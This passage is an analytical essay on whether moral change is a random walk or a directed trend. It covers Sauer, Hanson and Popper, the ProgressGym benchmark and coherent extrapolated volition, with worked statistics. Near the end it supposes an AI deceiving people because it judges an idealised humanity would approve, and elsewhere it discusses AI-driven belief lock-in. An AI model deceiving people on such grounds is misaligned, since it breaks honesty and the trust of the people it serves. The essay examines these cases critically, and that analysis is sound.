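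If values follow random walks, no position should be hard to leave. Trends should fade and reverse, and different societies should move in different directions. Suppose instead that history tends towards the right values, as the "arc of history" theory holds, and that the right score for some value is +0.8. Societies near +0.8 should then stay near it or soon return, and a society at −0.6 should move towards it over time, with some setbacks.

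The model for the fossil sticklebacks, in which selection pulls a trait towards an optimum, expresses the same idea. If the attracting position is 0.8 and a tenth of the remaining gap closes at each step, a society at −0.6 moves up by 0.14 on average in its next step, and one at 0.7 by 0.01. With random steps of 0.05, societies eventually vary around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Without the attraction, societies that all started at 0 would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 after 100 steps.

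If societies are being pulled towards an attractor, they should become more alike and approach it from both sides. Movement from one side is weaker evidence. When nearly every society starts close to −1 on some value, the average has almost no room to move except up, so its rise is a passive trend. Societies that have gone past the supposed attractor provide better evidence. A pull towards 0.8 should bring a society at 0.95 back down, but so would the upper limit of the scale, so researchers would have to separate the two effects.

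Schwitzgebel does not carry out the test, and he expects it would be hard to do well. Researchers would have to score the values of many cultures over centuries or millennia, although most people in the past left no record of their opinions. They would also have to score old texts without knowing which result a theory predicts, or the scoring would reintroduce the hindsight problem.

### Momentum and shared influences

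A trend can last for generations without a fixed direction behind it. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested that values may have momentum, so that a change in one direction makes another in the same direction more likely:

step(t) = φ·step(t−1) + e(t)

Suppose φ is 0.9 for yearly changes and support for some value rose by 1 point last year. The expected further rise is 5.9 points over the next 10 years and approaches 9 points in the long run. A straight-line forecast would give 10 points after 10 years, which is about 1.7 times the expected rise, and 50 points after 50 years, which is more than five times the expected rise.

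The reader had in mind a stronger form of momentum, in which a trend becomes more likely to continue the longer it lasts. A society would then take a random direction early on and keep to it. Telling this apart from a real moral arc would require comparing many separate societies, because if the direction were random, about half of them should have become set in the opposite one. Schwitzgebel accepts that trends within a culture may have inertia for decades or centuries, so he prefers to compare cultures.

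Comparing cultures helps only if they are reasonably independent. If 20 independent societies all moved the same way on some value, the odds against coincidence would be about 500,000 to 1. But societies trade, conquer and imitate one another. If the steps of N societies have a correlation of r with each other, their average contains about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)·r)

independent societies. With r = 0.5, 100 societies are worth only about two, and two societies move in the same direction half the time by chance. The most useful evidence would come from cultures that had little contact, which mostly means the distant past, where records are poorest.

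A shared direction might also have nothing to do with morality. Schwitzgebel credits François Kammerer with one example, "capitalist dominance". Another reader suggested that larger cooperating groups outcompete smaller ones, so loyalty widens from clans to tribes, nations and finally humanity. Much of what we call morality helps people cooperate, so this process could look like moral progress.

Forecasters can extrapolate such a direction as long as its cause continues, whether or not the direction is moral. The cause matters most when conditions change. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that technology has shifted moral views in roughly one direction so far, but that different technology could shift them back. Slavery might return, for example, if someone invented perfect mind control. A society that gave up slavery because it had recognised a moral truth would have more reason to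 resist its return than one that gave it up because it was no longer profitable.

### Sauer: societies keep and copy what works

In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer (2023) argues that social change has a real bias towards moral improvement, although no law guarantees improvement and there is no final state of perfection. He thinks this progress comes mainly from institutions, which store moral gains and pass them on, rather than from individuals becoming better people.

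Each generation copies its moral code imperfectly from the one before. Some of the errors are random, but others are not, because people are slightly more likely to keep and spread rules that make them better off, treat them more fairly or give them more freedom. People also move to societies that treat them well and imitate institutions that succeed elsewhere. Small improvements should therefore accumulate over many generations.

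Sauer's example is the law of the German town of Magdeburg, which more than 80 other cities copied directly during the Middle Ages. The law no longer held a man responsible for a murder his son had committed. Punishing only the murderer is fairer, and it deters crime better because criminals cannot shift part of the punishment onto their relatives. He thinks such moral advantages are among the reasons institutions spread.

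The example also shows how hard it is to isolate the moral part of the mechanism. Other cities may have copied Magdeburg because it was prosperous, and a prosperous city with unjust laws might have found imitators too. Migration and imitation also mostly reflect the preferences of people who are free to choose. Slaves could seldom leave for a fairer society, so their preferences had little effect on which institutions spread.

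A slight bias would be hard to detect in any single society. Suppose it moves a value by 0.01 per generation, and random steps have a standard deviation of 0.05. By the formula in the first section, the estimated drift would take 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, to be two standard errors from zero. With 20 independent societies, 5 generations would be enough.

Sauer believes the evidence already favours a direction, partly because the changes fit together. Societies that reject discrimination do not usually begin to oppose democracy or embrace aggressive war at the same time. Independent random walks would rarely produce such a consistent pattern, but a common cause could, and that cause need not be moral. For instance, greater wealth and security may make people more tolerant in several ways at once.

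He also answers the charge that believers in progress are congratulating themselves. He notes that we judge past science by present standards too, yet few people conclude that scientific progress is an illusion. He then imagines a society of chess players. If they woke up one morning as poker players, their new contempt for chess would be arbitrary. But their preference for poker would come from experience if some players had protested against the rules of chess, the society had adopted poker rules one at a time, more people had been content with each change, and neighbouring societies had copied them.

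This reply works only if people who have experienced both sets of rules prefer the later ones. Gradual change is not enough, since a random walk is gradual too. Researchers can test for this preference by studying migrants or people who have lived through a reform. The views of people who grew up under the new rules are much weaker evidence.

A harder problem for forecasting is that Sauer's theory is compatible with many different outcomes. He accepts that almost nothing happened for most of human history and that societies can regress or become stuck. He suggests that progress may come in S-shaped phases, and that after each phase a society may enter a new one or decline. A forecaster would need to know where a society is on its current curve, but the early part of an S-shaped curve reveals little about where it will level off.

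### Hanson: too few cultures and too little selection

The economist Robin Hanson also starts from competition between cultures, but he thinks this competition has stopped working. He calls the result "cultural drift", using "drift" as biologists do, to mean undirected change. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he compares cultures to a cloud of points that has to follow a moving region in which cultures thrive. Points inside the region multiply, and those that leave it shrink or die. Whether the cloud keeps up depends on how many cultures there are, how strongly selection favours the successful ones, how fast the region moves, and how much cultures change for reasons unrelated to the region.

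Hanson believes that all four were favourable in 1700. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each of roughly a thousand people. Many lived close to starvation, so harmful customs had severe consequences. Technology and other conditions changed slowly, over about a thousand years, and people tried to live as their parents had. Since then, nation-building has merged the peasant cultures into one or two hundred national ones, whose elites increasingly share a single culture. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises the rest of his case, which is that cultures hardly ever die now that the world is richer, healthier and more peaceful, and that activism and competition for status among elites have made values change faster.

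A calculation shows why the number of cultures matters. Suppose the best level of some value moves by 0.2 in one generation, while cultures take random steps of 0.05. The chance that a given culture moves far enough in the right direction is about 3 in 100,000. Among 300,000 cultures, about ten would, and the others could copy them or give way to them. Among 200 nations, the chance that even one would is less than 1 per cent.

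This calculation leaves out an advantage of modern cultures, their ability to study a problem and change on purpose. Hanson's view that selection between cultures matters more than change within them rests largely on analogies. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* reconstructs a talk in which he reasons from species to cultures, and in the interview he adds a comparison with companies. These analogies suggest a mechanism, but they can't show how strong it is in human societies.

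Hanson's main evidence that something has gone wrong is falling birth rates. He attributes the fall to about half a dozen cultural trends and finds it puzzling that they all point the same way. Six independent random walks would all move in the same direction only about 3 per cent of the time, so the pattern suggests a common cause more than undirected change. But he picked these trends because they lower birth rates, and a fair count would include trends that raise them, so the coincidence may be less striking than it looks.

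Hanson's standard for "going wrong" also differs from Sauer's. Hanson considers a culture good if it survives and grows, even if it is unjust. A culture with many slaves and many children could do better by this standard than a tolerant culture with few children. Both men could be right about the past two centuries, because values may have become both fairer and less suited to survival.

The two theories conflict more clearly over what happens as societies become alike. Sauer takes convergence as a sign that good institutions are spreading. But his mechanism depends on people comparing societies, and once every society has copied the same institutions, people have fewer alternatives to copy or move to. Hanson's argument would then apply even if the earlier convergence had been an improvement. In forecasting terms, Sauer expects the old drift to continue, with interruptions, while Hanson thinks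 a structural break has already occurred.

### Trends that last only while their conditions do

The philosopher Karl Popper criticised predictions of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where he argued against the belief that history follows laws of development that let us foresee its course. A law, in his sense, holds wherever its conditions are met, whereas a trend is something that happened in a particular place and period, and it continues only as long as the conditions that produced it.

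Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints the passage in which Popper calls it a mistake to believe in "absolute trends", which supposedly continue whatever the conditions. One of his examples is a general tendency towards a better and happier state. Another is Marx's trend towards an accumulation of the means of production, which we should hardly expect to continue if the population were falling rapidly. Popper recommends trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear. He thinks believers in a law of history cannot do this for their favourite trend.

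According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought astronomers' ability to predict eclipses far ahead was a special case, because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, unlike human societies. He also argued that history depends partly on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover only later. This argument applies directly to moral history if new facts help change moral views.

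Popper also argued that we cannot test a law of development on a single, unique process, just as observing one caterpillar, however carefully, would not help us predict that it will become a butterfly. This argument may go too far, because Schwitzgebel's test uses many societies, which offer repeated cases to the extent that they are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a 1980 reply in which Hudelson argues that Popper failed to show that there can be no laws of social development. And extrapolation does not need a law. A random walk with drift gives a forecast that holds if the rule for the steps stays the same.

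Popper's distinction is most useful for long forecasts. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, points out that the further ahead we project a trend, the more likely its conditions are to change or something else is to interfere. He adds that we can never be sure we know all the conditions. Sauer's trend, for example, seems to need prosperity, freedom to move, lasting institutions, and different societies to learn from. Suppose each condition has a 90 per cent chance of lasting through each 50-year period, independently of the others. The chance that all four last is then 66 per cent over 50 years and 43 per cent over a century, before we allow for any condition nobody has thought of.

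## Two proposals to have AI extrapolate human values

Some researchers want AI systems to anticipate how human values will change instead of adopting present ones, so it matters whether moral trends last. Two proposals would do this by "extrapolating" human values, in different senses of the word. ProgressGym, a collection of historical texts, models and tests, treats values as a time series and extends their past path into the future. The other proposal is that a very powerful AI should work out people's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what they would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and act on it.

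Suppose support for long prison sentences has risen for decades because more and more people wrongly believe that long sentences deter crime. Continuing that trend, as in ProgressGym, would predict even more support. Coherent extrapolated volition is based on what people would want if they knew the facts, which would probably mean less support. A random walk in past values is therefore a direct problem for ProgressGym, but only an indirect one for coherent extrapolated volition.

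### How ProgressGym represents past values

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that AI models trained on present-day preferences could spread present-day moral mistakes and make them harder to correct. For instance, a chatbot trained on European opinion in 1700 might have helped keep slavery respectable. They propose "progress alignment", in which AI learns how values have changed and allows for further change.

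This requires a record of past values. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, Qiu and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Llama 3 on texts from that century, which gave them 18 models. The 38 gigabytes of text include books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. In the experiments, the nine smaller models stand in for the people of their centuries.

The researchers measure a model's values by asking it 5,104 multiple-choice questions, such as whether being a team player is more important than expressing oneself. They record how likely the model is to choose each answer and combine these probabilities into scores on 19 dimensions, including loyalty, fairness and several views of the world. They then compare two models by the cosine similarity of their scores, which is 1 if the scores are in the same proportions.

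The framework sets three challenges, each moving through the centuries in order. In PG-Follow, an AI model receives each century's preferences and has to match that century's values. In PG-Predict, it receives the same preferences but is also scored on how well it matches later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the AI and a model representing the public influence each other. The public model learns partly from the AI's answers and partly from the next century's historical model, and the score depends on how closely the public model matches later centuries. In the pseudocode, however, the AI learns from the original historical models instead of the public it has influenced.

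PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve both count resemblance to the values of later centuries as progress. Values that followed a random walk would also count as progressing, as in the previous section's hindsight argument. A high score can show that an algorithm anticipated a change, but not that the change was an improvement.

### The cost of extrapolating a random walk

The simplest algorithms, which Qiu and colleagues call "lifelong", train the AI on the latest century's preferences, in effect forecasting no change. The "extrapolative" algorithms first forecast a later century's preferences and then train the AI on that forecast.

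The paper describes the order of an extrapolation inconsistently. In its main definition, order 1 forecasts no change and order 2 extends a straight line through the last two centuries. In an appendix theorem, order 1 is a straight line and order 2 is a quadratic curve through the last three centuries. A footnote supports the appendix version by treating the lifelong algorithms as order 0. Under the main definition, the order-1 algorithm would be the same as the lifelong one, so there would have been no reason to test both.

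If values follow a random walk without drift, each extra order makes the forecast worse. Let each step have variance 1. The errors one century ahead are

no change: y(n+1) − y(n) = e(n+1)

linear: y(n+1) − [2y(n) − y(n−1)] = e(n+1) − e(n)

quadratic: y(n+1) − [3y(n) − 3y(n−1) + y(n−2)] = e(n+1) − 2e(n) + e(n−1)

The steps are independent, so the variance of each error is the sum of the squared coefficients: 1 for no change, 1 + 1 = 2 for linear, and 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 for quadratic. The linear forecast repeats the last step, which adds that step's randomness to the randomness of the next one. The quadratic forecast also adds the difference between the last two steps.

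Errors in measuring values have a similar effect. The last two rows of the table describe a value that never changes, but that researchers measure each century with an independent error of variance 1.

| Process and horizon | No change | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, one century ahead | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Random walk, two centuries ahead | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| Fixed value with measurement error, one century ahead | 2 | 6 | 20 |
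| Fixed value with measurement error, two centuries ahead | 2 | 14 | 110 |

Drift can make extrapolation worthwhile, but the linear method estimates it from a single step. One century ahead, the method beats the no-change forecast only if the drift per century is larger than the standard deviation of the steps. By the formula in the first section, averaging all eight changes between the nine centuries would reduce the error variance from 2 to 1.125 times the variance of a step. The forecast would then beat no change if the drift were more than about a third of the standard deviation of the steps. ProgressGym's experiments did not include such a method.

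The algorithms forecast which of two answers each century's model prefers, coded as +1 or −1, rather than forecasting the 19 value scores directly. If a preference has just changed from −1 to +1, the linear forecast is 3 for the next century and 5 for the one after, so the algorithm includes that example three or five times in the training data. If the preference has not changed, the forecast is 1. A linear forecast can therefore emphasise recent changes, but it never predicts a new one.

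A quadratic forecast can predict a reversal, sometimes for the strange reason that a preference has stopped changing. If a preference was −1 two centuries ago and has been +1 in the two most recent records, the forecast for the next century is −1. The same arithmetic would forecast the return of slavery just after abolition had become settled opinion.

### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues combined each algorithm with two standard training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the AI to get high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the AI on the preferences without a scoring model. The table shows results for versions that restart from the original AI model each century, except in PG-Coevolve, where the AI keeps building on its earlier training.

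| Algorithm | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest preferences | 4.3 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 31.3 | 36.7 |
| Order 1, one century ahead | 6.2 | 6.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 | 36.5 |
| Order 2, two centuries ahead | 6.8 | 6.6 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 39.0 |
| Perfect score | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

With DPO, scores on PG-Follow and PG-Predict fall as the order rises. The same happens when the AI builds on its earlier training. Even in the challenge designed to reward prediction, the best result (31.7) came from training on the latest preferences without any forecast. We would expect this ranking from a random walk, but measurement error would produce it too. The differences are also small. The order-2 algorithm both uses a higher order and forecasts further ahead, so the results cannot separate the two effects.

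The table shows the reverse ranking for RLHF, but this probably has little to do with history. Repeated RLHF sometimes damaged a model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions, and a century in which it gave no meaningful answers scored zero. When the order-1 algorithm built on its earlier training, it scored 0.6 out of 8 on PG-Follow. Qiu and colleagues attribute the order-2 algorithm's success with RLHF to its greater stability.

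The researchers were also surprised that order 1 always lost to either order 0 or order 2, and took this as a hint that moral progress is complex. In most comparisons, though, order 1 came between the other two, so one of them had to beat it. The clearest success for extrapolation is the order-2 score in PG-Coevolve, but RLHF on the latest preferences came close, at 38.6. The scores have no margins of error, and Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and far from conclusive.

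### Texts are not a population

A more basic objection is that ProgressGym measures surviving texts, and most people in the past left none. A 13th-century monk is far more likely to appear in the record than a 13th-century farm worker. Opinion surveys sample the public, but they cover less than a century.

The mix of texts also changes over time, which can look like a change in values. Legal and government documents make up about two-thirds of the text, and much of the rest comes from a collection of early English books. If one century's texts are mainly religious books and a later century's are mainly court records, the later century will seem less religious even if its people were not. Nearly all the documents are in English, so the data cover at most one group of related cultures and include no independent histories to compare.

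Some dates are misleading too. One sample text is an abridged work of criticism by Lord Kames, who died in 1782. The data set dates it to 1831, the year of the abridgement, so it helps represent 19th-century values.

The historical models may also contain modern values, because Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on the older texts. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models are limited in how well they reflect historical trends. They found that the models for all nine centuries were similar on the dimensions taken from moral foundations research. They suggest that basic morality may have been stable, but models that had learned little from the old texts would give the same result.

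Continuing a trend also cannot produce a moral idea that nobody has had yet. Qiu and colleagues think new concepts have been a main cause of moral progress and suggest that AI could help by reasoning about moral philosophy. Adding such reasoning would bring their approach closer to coherent extrapolated volition.

### When the forecaster changes the values

ProgressGym's lead author has since turned from forecasting to the danger of lock-in, in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who consult the same AI while trying to estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements. The AI learns from their beliefs, and they treat its answers as independent evidence, although those answers partly repeat what they told it.

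Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group reaches the truth if

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ ≤ 1

Above this threshold, it becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. People count the early measurements repeatedly as they circulate, so later evidence cannot outweigh them. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users, both of which would work against lock-in.

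The researchers also found that in real conversations with ChatGPT models, the diversity of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, though in some cases it increased over time. This fits the feedback model, but new versions may also have attracted different users or uses.

This kind of feedback would make it harder to judge an extrapolation of values. A currency trader who acts on a forecast tends to remove the predicted change, but an AI that promotes the values it forecasts may bring them about. Its forecasts would then look accurate even if values would otherwise have followed a random walk.

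### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving a superintelligent AI a goal that does not depend on a historical trend: "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. The AI should rely on the extrapolation where it converges and where different people's wishes agree.

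Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. An AI that knows where the diamond is can work this out without a record of Fred's past choices.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope would grow stronger over the years and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Here the extrapolation corrects Fred's motives as well as his factual beliefs.

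Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less reliable. "Spread" is how unpredictable or random the result is. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

### How the random-walk objection reaches it

Growing up further together is the part of the proposal that most resembles a continuation of history. To extrapolate it, the AI has to predict how people would influence one another, and past societies are the main evidence about that. If we cannot tell past moral change from a random walk, it is unclear why an AI should continue the process. Liking the results so far is a poor reason, by the hindsight argument. Similarly, we may be glad that evolution produced us, but few people would let it determine what happens next.

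More knowledge might not remove the randomness, because values also depend on circumstances and mood. The same person may want different things when rich or poor, calm or angry, admired or ignored. Learning more facts does not settle which of these states reveals what the person truly values.

The result may also depend on the order in which people hear arguments. Someone who first becomes convinced that moral intuitions are reliable may later reject an argument for giving most of their income to strangers, because its conclusion seems absurd. If they had heard that argument first and accepted it, they might have concluded that their intuitions were unreliable.

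A standard example from probability theory shows how much the order of arguments can matter. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball, representing two moral outlooks. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw represents an argument, which is more likely to favour the outlook the person already leans towards. The share of red balls eventually settles, but is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the final share still has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. So if someone reaches a settled view after long reflection, that is not evidence that reflection had to lead to it.

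### Reflection is not history

One reply is that reflection removes many of the causes that make history erratic. Past values changed partly because of conquests, epidemics and the fortunes of particular rulers. An extrapolation can leave these out, and Yudkowsky allows it to exclude social influences that people would not want it to follow. Even if moral history were a pure random walk, Fred would still want box B. This reply is convincing for mistakes about facts, but much less so for choices about what kind of person to become. Yudkowsky says uncertainty about such a choice could affect hundreds or millions of other decisions.

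Reflection can also look undirected even when it leads to the truth. If you expect an argument to make you more confident of a claim, you already have a reason to be more confident now. A rational person's expected change in belief is therefore zero. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this principle to language models by measuring how well a model's initial belief predicts its later change in belief. If a model usually moves from 70 per cent confidence to 80, and from 30 to 20, its starting point predicts the change, which suggests that it is entrenching its initial beliefs instead of responding to evidence.

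Such a belief differs from a random walk because its movements must eventually shrink. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident of a claim and will eventually become certain that it is true or false. The expected sum of their squared changes in belief is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A random walk with steps of 0.05 reaches that sum after 96 steps, and the sum keeps growing. An AI with more information may also be able to predict changes that the person cannot, as with Fred's diamond. But this reasoning assumes that the question has a right answer. If a moral view is only a preference, its movements need not shrink.

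### Acting only where wishes agree

Another reply is that the AI should do little when the extrapolation is random. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable. It would need more agreement to steer people towards a specific future than to prevent one. If people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic overall, the attempt to carry them out should fail visibly and safely.

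This protects against independent randomness. Suppose 1,000 people reflect separately on a yes-or-no question, and each is equally likely to answer yes or no. The share answering "yes" will nearly always be between 47 and 53 per cent, so the AI will find no agreement to act on.

Now suppose the same people influence one another and always end up agreeing, but are equally likely to agree on "yes" or "no". Every extrapolation then shows complete agreement, and an AI that runs only one will act on an effectively random answer. In the lock-in model, a group can become unanimous by amplifying early errors. To detect this, the AI has to repeat the extrapolation under slightly different conditions and check whether the group reaches the same answer. Yudkowsky's proposal calls for measuring spread, but its safety depends on how well the AI does this.

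Doing nothing can also cause harm. For example, if people's extrapolated wishes about how to treat animals conflict, leaving the matter open allows present practices to continue.

### Three hypotheses about where reflection leads

Whether coherent extrapolated volition would give the AI much to do depends on how reflection changes people's values. Reflection may lead people who start with different values to the same views, or to different views that depend on where they started. The result may also be random, so that even the same person could end up with very different values. Repeating the extrapolation would distinguish these hypotheses.

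| Hypothesis | Same person, repeated reflection | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Same result | Same result |
| Dependence on starting point | Same result | Different results |
| Random outcome | Different results | Different results |

The outcome may depend on the question. People might converge on rejecting torture, disagree predictably about the value of tradition, and reach random conclusions about which new kinds of experience are worth creating.

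Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, depicts reflection as at least partly a random walk. It argues that present agreement is weak evidence of convergence, because people have reflected so little. Two people who start at the same spot must still be close together after walking 10 metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by 5 degrees, the distance between them will grow from 0.9 metres to nearly 9 miles.

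Moorhouse and MacAskill give two other reasons to discount present agreement. People with different ultimate values all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Many also adopt the views around them to avoid conflict. The Mormon Church, for instance, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Both kinds of agreement may disappear once people have the technology to pursue their ultimate values and less need to conform.

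They doubt that superintelligent advisers would lead everyone to agree. Better advice would remove factual mistakes and errors of logic, but people could still start with different values and choose different ways of reflecting. Even two people who both came to believe that only happiness matters would still have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it. If they had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, they would have only an 11 per cent chance of agreeing on all ten.

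Convergence is more likely if there are objective moral truths that reflection can discover, but Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people might find these truths strange and decline to act on them. They consider two scenarios more likely than the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. In one, there is almost no convergence. In the other, many kinds of mind converge because something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments, leads them to the same views. They think shared human preferences are too weak to produce precise agreement on their own.

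*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an online essay, points out that people who accept objective moral truths and people who reject them could make the same prediction about convergence, so we can investigate the question before philosophers agree about moral truth. The persuasion experiment described earlier offers a little evidence for convergence, because arguments about care and fairness could sway Americans across the political spectrum. But a shift after a few arguments, like the 10-metre walk, is compatible with all three hypotheses.

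AI could eventually provide a better test. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that people will be able to run billions of simulated reflections using different starting points and methods. Researchers could then change the order of the arguments and see whether the conclusions change. They would also need to use differently trained models, since runs on a single model may agree only because they share its biases.

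### Doing without an endpoint

Some researchers reject the search for values that everyone would eventually share. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence (2024)* denies that people's varied moral cultures have a common human core that an AI could uncover. *Positive Alignment (2026)* aims to help people flourish now, without assuming that their different goals lead to one coherent endpoint.

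*Position (2026)* proposes a minimum standard instead. It argues that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help with almost any goal, so an AI can follow them without first solving the whole extrapolation problem. Researchers can also check an AI's accuracy today, but not what an idealised humanity would want. If an AI concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of some kindly deception, it would deceive people under coherent extrapolated volition, which the minimum standard would forbid. The standard doesn't settle most moral disagreements, including how to treat animals or future generations, which the paper would leave to a plurality of views.
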